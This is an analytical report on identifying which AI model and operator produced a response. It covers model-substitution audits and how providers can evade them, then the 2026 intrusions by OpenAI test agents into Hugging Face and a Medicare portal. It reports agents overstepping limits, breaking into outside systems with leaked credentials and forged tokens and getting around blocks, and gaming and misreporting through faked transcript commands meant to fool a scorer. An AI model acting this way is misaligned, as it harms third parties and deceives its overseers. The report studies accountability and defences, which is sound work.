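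Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tried to check such claims from the answers alone. In *Model Equality Testing*, they sent the same prompts to a provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and collected about ten answers to each prompt from both. Their test measures how often two answers have the same token or character in the same position. It flags the provider if answers from the provider and the trusted copy match each other less often than answers from the same source do, by more than chance would explain. In simulations, it detected changes such as quantisation in a median of 77.4% of trials.

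Gao and colleagues then tested 31 interfaces to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Quantisation, fine-tuning or a software error could also change the answers, so a failure doesn't prove that the provider had swapped the model. But some of the differences were larger than those between Llama and an entirely different model. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any change that could alter the outputs. One of these, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses.

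A provider that expects such a test can make it much less effective. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the original. When one in five answers came from the quantised model, Gao's test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at distinguishing quantised models from the originals. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, since a hidden instruction could make it give its name as Llama.

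*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 interfaces in late 2025 at three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It used fingerprinting, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models' answers. Eleven of the 24 interfaces matched a different model from the one the service claimed to sell. In a separate trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that 3% rate, it would be expected to wrongly flag about one of 24 honest interfaces, far fewer than the 11 mismatches found.

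Some of the individual matches are hard to believe, however. The model that two services sold as GPT-5 had a fingerprint matching GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in a difficult mathematics competition. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored just 3.33% on the same problems. The services may have used the small model for only some requests, or the fingerprint may have been wrong. In four other failures, the match was a newer or larger model from the same company, which a service would be unlikely to substitute to save money. The 11 failures are good evidence that something was wrong, but weaker evidence of which model was running.

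A correct fingerprint can also mislead, because an investigator who checks only the model's identity would miss a drop in its performance. All three services appeared to serve the real Gemini-2.5-flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced how much the model could reason before answering.

### One test, step by step

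*API-TAIL* (Haocheng Mei, Yuchuan Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that allows for differences in settings among honest providers. The test needs only one answer per prompt, but the auditor must have a copy of the weights of the model the provider claims to run.

The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses the claimed model to score each answer. A token is more surprising if the model gave it a lower probability. If $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$, $H_t$ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance, the answer's score is

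$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

If an answer's total surprise is 78, and the expected total under the model is 60 with a standard deviation of 5, the answer would score (78 − 60) ÷ 5 = 3.6. Answers that the claimed model generated should mostly score close to zero.

Next, the auditor allows for the provider's settings, because a higher temperature makes all the answers more surprising even if the model is genuine. The auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures, from 0.30 to 1.80, and uses the temperature at which the scores add up to almost zero. Answers from another model should still stand out individually.

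Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the total with a threshold. To set the threshold, she runs the genuine model with 16 to 19 combinations of plausible settings and counts the high scores from each. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7, so she would flag the provider at eight high scores.

The developers of the test tried it on 26 interfaces that they had reason to consider honest. To simulate cheating, they replaced a random 10% of the genuine model's answers with those of a closely related model:

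| Claimed model and length of answers | Highest false-alarm rate for any provider | Audits that detected the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | 6.9% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in provider fees and took a few minutes of computing, so a firm like Alder could afford to repeat it every week if its model had public weights. But the detection rate depends heavily on the substitute. The 69% is for an earlier Qwen model from an outside provider. When the substituted answers came from the same earlier model on its developer's own platform, the test never detected more than 7% of substitutions, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

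The test can also flag a provider that is running the right model. One provider openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An investigator would want to know about that prompt, but adding it doesn't change which model is running.

Cai and colleagues describe a more effective evasion than swapping answers at random, in which the provider recognises likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The ordinary prompts in *API-TAIL* are harder to recognise than questions from a published exam, but a provider could still use the genuine model for all of a new customer's prompts in the first month. If a model's weights are secret, only its developer can run the test.

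These tests also assess an interface over a period, but the investigator wants to know which model produced one response at 02:13. A provider that passes in October may have used another model in August. If Alder saved the response and the weights are public, she could score it on its own. But the test tolerates between five and eight high scores in 200 answers, so a single high score would prove very little. Outside auditors have even less to work with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that they usually see only what the service shows its users and must check it afterwards, without control over the prompts or access to internal logs.

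### Better evidence than the provider's word

The simplest improvement would be for the provider to sign a statement with every response, giving the response code, the time, the model version and hashes of the prompt and the answer. Alder then couldn't change the model field without invalidating the signature, and the provider couldn't easily deny making the statement. A dishonest provider could still sign a false statement, but an investigator who later obtained the provider's internal records could prove it was false.

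Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. In a process called attestation, the processor measures the software and weights loaded there and signs the result. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider would also need to sign each answer with a key that exists only in the protected area. Otherwise it could give the customer an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

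This protection need not be slow. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced 2.88% less text per second, and the first token took 16.18% longer to arrive. The slowdown might differ for a larger model spread over many chips. Cai and colleagues regard the protection as the most robust defence against model substitution, but providers have to choose to offer it. Mathematical proofs of each calculation would remove the need to trust the chip, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a tiny image model.

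The attestation gives the investigator a hash, which she has to compare with a published one. For an open model, the developer can publish the hash of the official weights, and anyone who downloads the file can check it. Publishing a hash of secret weights is still useful, because it commits the developer to one file that a court-appointed expert could inspect later. A provider that uses a quantised copy would need to publish a separate hash and explain how it made the copy.

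Hadfield and colleagues propose an "agent bill of materials" that would list the models an agent uses, the evaluations that the agent or its models have undergone, and the company that provides the agent. An investigator who learned that one version of tarn-large was faulty could search a registry of these lists for other agents that use it. But the list would describe the agent as its provider registered it, so it wouldn't show which of two listed models responded at 02:13. It would also need dates, like Alder's register of supervisors, because an agent's components change.

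### Why the model does not lead to the accountable person

Hadfield and colleagues list the agent's principal separately from the bill of materials. This makes sense because thousands of firms may use tarn-large-2026-08-14, so the version doesn't identify Alder. Kech, of GLEIF, likewise argues that model identifiers do not show who is accountable. He also wrote in August 2026 that research on identifying models as they change was promising but not yet in production.

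The response code is more useful for finding the firm. If Tarn runs the model itself, it can look up r-902 in its own records and find the customer account that paid for the response. This doesn't identify Alder if it bought access through a reseller. The shadow services that Zhang and colleagues studied buy access under their own credentials, so the developer's records would show the reseller's account. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

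If a model's weights are open, the developer may have no record of its use, because anyone can download the model and run it on a rented computer without sending the developer a request. An exact hash would identify the file and the developer that published it, but not the person who ran it. A fraudster could also fine-tune the model to ignore its safety training. The new weights would have a new hash that appears on no public list, and the developer might have no way to tell who made them.

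## Would identifiers have traced the agents behind the 2026 intrusions?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion by AI agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had logged more than 17,000 actions and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know who was running the agents or which model they used, not even whether it was a hosted model or an open one that anyone could download.

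The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI did not know that the agents had entered another company's systems.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Detected the intruder and cut off its access | Did not know its agents were involved |
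| 16 July | Disclosed the intrusion, operator unknown | Still unaware of its part |
| 17 July | Heard from OpenAI as a customer | Asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Still did not know the operator | Investigated an alert in its own systems and saw no connection |
| 20 July | Said it had already revoked two credentials that OpenAI had found | Concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
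| 21 July | Said it believed there was no malicious intent | Admitted responsibility publicly |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. Accounts differ on when OpenAI first made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists both the first contact and the disclosure under 16 July, in a timeline he drew up from a video of OpenAI's conference talk. The technical report dates the contact to 17 July, as does Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, which relies on that report. The 17th is more likely, because the report gives the two events separate dates.

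The match on 20 July began with an account at an outside storage service that the technical report calls Organization 1. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from that account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

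Nobody designed these clues for tracing agents. The credentials gave access to Hugging Face, and the storage account belonged to someone whose password or key had leaked. Only the hostname pointed to OpenAI. But attackers often send traffic through a victim's server, so Hugging Face could reasonably have taken OpenAI for another victim. The two firms identified the operator by comparing what each had found.

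By OpenAI's dates, this took nine days from the start of the intrusion and four days from Hugging Face's disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, gives roughly ten days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the public admission came five days after the disclosure.

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Tracing the traffic made no difference because nobody acted on the finding. The technical report doesn't name the employees involved, so an outsider can trace the intrusion to a firm and its models but not to a supervisor.

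### What OpenAI's records added

OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine its records: two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

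The researchers could not simply count credentials. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the server that held an earlier board, and the agents then found a way to post without any. They signed their messages with names they made up, often based on their tasks. Two agents with the same task called themselves PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE[big].

Wijk and colleagues therefore worked from about 1,300 transcripts, OpenAI's step-by-step records of what each agent did. To check how complete the collection was, they took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

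The transcripts were imperfect evidence. They lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. All the fakes that the researchers found were small tests, but they could have missed more convincing ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts are probably about right, but they may not be exact.

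Hugging Face could not have produced these counts from its side. In a later account, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it attributed about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 clusters, to "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular. Hugging Face also depended on OpenAI to identify the models. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in its statement of 21 July. No outsider had a copy of the unreleased model, so a fingerprint test could hardly have identified it.

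### A misleading label

Some of the agents' actions came through a container, an isolated space for running software, on the cloud service Modal. The software in it was labeled CyberGym, the name of an older benchmark from the Berkeley researchers who also created ExploitGym, so an investigator who trusted the label would have gone to the wrong people.

On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its published account of these third parties, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The maintainers of ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the software on Modal under the name CyberGym, with an entry point that the original does not provide. The benchmark's creator said that many copies exist and that he did not know who had set up this one, according to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*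 (2026).

Like an AI system's name in a request, the label was no evidence of who had put it there.

### Two slower cases

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not notice. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the access after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it reviewed its models' earlier activity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's account, dates the finding to mid-August.

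OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff read the email the next day, according to Bot Mutiny. The agency informed Australia's cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

In the other case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Meta also reported an intrusion by its models during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

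| Case | First access | Link to the AI company found | Affected party informed | Where the link came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, after 9 days | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared clues |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August, after about 8 weeks | 10 September, after 84 days | OpenAI's review of its own records |
| Three organisations | April at the earliest | By 30 July, after up to 4 months | Public on 30 July | Anthropic's disclosure |

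The last row is the least certain, because a disclosure date doesn't show when Anthropic made the connection, who noticed it first or whether the three organisations already knew.

### When the agent shows no identifier, or someone else's

None of the identifier schemes proposed for AI agents was in use in these cases, so how they would have performed can only be inferred from the facts.

If OpenAI had given every test agent an instance ID, it would still have had little reason to make the ExploitGym agents show it to outside websites, because they were not supposed to reach the internet. Even if OpenAI had required this, the ID might not have reached Hugging Face. The agents got there partly through other people's machines and public web tools, which would probably have passed on an ID only if the agent had included it in its instructions to them. A pairwise pseudonymous code from a registry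 would have failed in the same way, since the registry cannot look up a code that nobody has recorded.

The agents may not have wanted to hide from people. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents falsified records to fool their test's automatic scorer, not human investigators. Such an agent might leave its ID in place as long as the ID caused no trouble. But the faked commands show that these agents could falsify records within their reach, so an investigator could not rely on an ID that the agent attached.

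Borrowed credentials are a greater danger because they cause actions to be traced to the wrong person. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. If an agent used one, Hugging Face's log would record its actions as those of a real customer, whose only part in them was letting a credential leak. According to OpenAI's July statement, the agents used other people's accounts at four outside services in all during the incident.

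In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had not needed a private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny. A log of the portal's users would therefore not have included the agent.

### Refusing agents without an identifier

A website could turn away any agent that does not identify itself. This rule would have done little for Hugging Face if it had accepted ordinary user credentials as identification, because the agents already had 14.

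The rule would have been stronger if each credential had worked only with a matching secret key, as NIST recommends, because copying a credential from a public dataset would then not have been enough. Nobody has tested this protection against agents as capable as these. It also doesn't protect against forgeries signed with a website's own key, and the agents later used a token they had forged with signing material from Hugging Face itself.

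The Medicare portal served the public, so its operators would have needed a way to distinguish agents from people. Requiring everyone to log in would have been a heavy burden for a site that publishes statistics. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "found a way around those blocks". The agent might also have evaded an identity check.

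Refusing unidentified agents would work better for a few sensitive functions, such as uploading files that a website's own servers will process. Hugging Face could also have given each unidentified agent a provisional code, as brokers do for undeclared large traders. The code would have linked the agent's actions to one another without revealing its operator.

### Identifiers from the network or the host

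An identifier is more reliable if the agent can't remove it. A firm's network could mark all outgoing traffic, whatever its agents do. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the network can't simply write the firm's name into each request. But the recipient sees the network address a request came from, and OpenAI could publish a list of the addresses its research systems use.

The hostname in Hugging Face's investigation was a trace of OpenAI's equipment, and it helped to confirm the match on 20 July. This suggests that a published list could help, since it would have made such a trace easier to recognise. Hugging Face would still have had to ask whether OpenAI was the source or another victim.

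OpenAI would have had to mark traffic at the outermost edge of its network. Marking it only at the approved gateway for web access would have missed the ExploitGym agents' traffic, because they used another way out.

Relays make tracing harder. When an agent sends a request through a container on Modal, Hugging Face sees Modal's address. An investigator then has to ask each host in turn where the request came from. Tracing a request through three hosts would take six weeks if each took the ten business days that US brokers usually have to answer a blue-sheet request. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days without any such system. Some hosts might also have deleted their logs by the time they were asked.

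In the Medicare case, Services Australia could have traced the agent to OpenAI within minutes if the agent had connected directly from an address on a published list. But someone would have had to notice the intrusion first. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect it. If nobody is examining a log, an identifier in it becomes useful only when something else prompts someone to look.

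### Customer records at hosting firms

Cloud companies know who pays for their machines, so an investigator could ask them for a name. In the Hugging Face case, Modal's records would have led to the customer who had set up the CyberGym software, not to the operator of the agents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports Modal's chief technology officer as saying that this customer had left open an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code. Organization 1's customer records would likewise have led to the person whose credential had leaked.

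Finding the customer is still useful, because the customer's machine may hold evidence of who was using it. Hugging Face reconstructed the 17,600 actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox. Both firms had seen the Organization 1 account, which showed, regardless of who owned it, that they were probably investigating the same agents. The CAT's customer codes also connect activity in different places before anyone knows whose it is.

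Customer records would have been more helpful at the source of the traffic. OpenAI's research systems ran at least partly on a public cloud. If an investigator had traced the traffic back to that cloud, the provider's records should have identified OpenAI as the customer, but not which of its tests or agents was responsible.

### A duty to search one's own logs

The facts most strongly support a duty on firms that run agents to search their own logs when someone discloses an attack of unknown origin. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was among the victims. OpenAI found its own part in the attack only because of a separate alert two days later.

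A search of OpenAI's systems on 16 July would probably have identified the agents. The systems held the transcripts and a message board where the agents had discussed Hugging Face and shared its credentials. OpenAI later used a simple text search to select 1,196 relevant transcripts for the outside researchers, though by then it knew the board's name. A search for "Hugging Face" alone would also have returned many innocent results, because AI developers use the site constantly.

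Hugging Face could have made the search easier. Its disclosure described how the agents behaved but did not include account names, hostnames or anything else another firm could look for. For example, the company could have published hashes of the stolen credentials after revoking them. Every firm that runs agents could then have hashed the credentials in its own files and looked for a match. Publishing these hashes would be safer than publishing hashes of social security numbers, because access tokens are usually too long and random for anyone to recover by trying every possibility.

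OpenAI's agents had been posting Hugging Face credentials on the board since 10 July, so such a search could have found the match on the day of the disclosure, four days before it was actually found. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by then, but an earlier match might have led OpenAI to end its tests before 19 July, when agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's own systems. No one has tried this method on a case like this.

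The Medicare case shows that a search can find an intrusion the victim has missed, and that the duty to search must extend beyond the attack that prompted it. Australia had not disclosed anything, and OpenAI found the access only because it reviewed other activity after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic and Meta also made their disclosures in the weeks after that attack. The timing is consistent with firms checking their records in response, but alone does not prove it.

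The duty would need a deadline for telling the victim. Nearly a third of the 84-day delay came after OpenAI had found the Medicare access. OpenAI wanted to give the agencies a full account once its investigation was complete, and has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny. A register of security contacts would also help, so that the warning does not go to a general inbox.

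A search works only if the firm keeps good records and reports what it finds. OpenAI had transcripts for most of the agents involved, and it admitted responsibility the day after the match. A criminal group running agents on rented machines would do neither, and its victims would have to trace the agents through networks, hosts and customer records, which is much slower.
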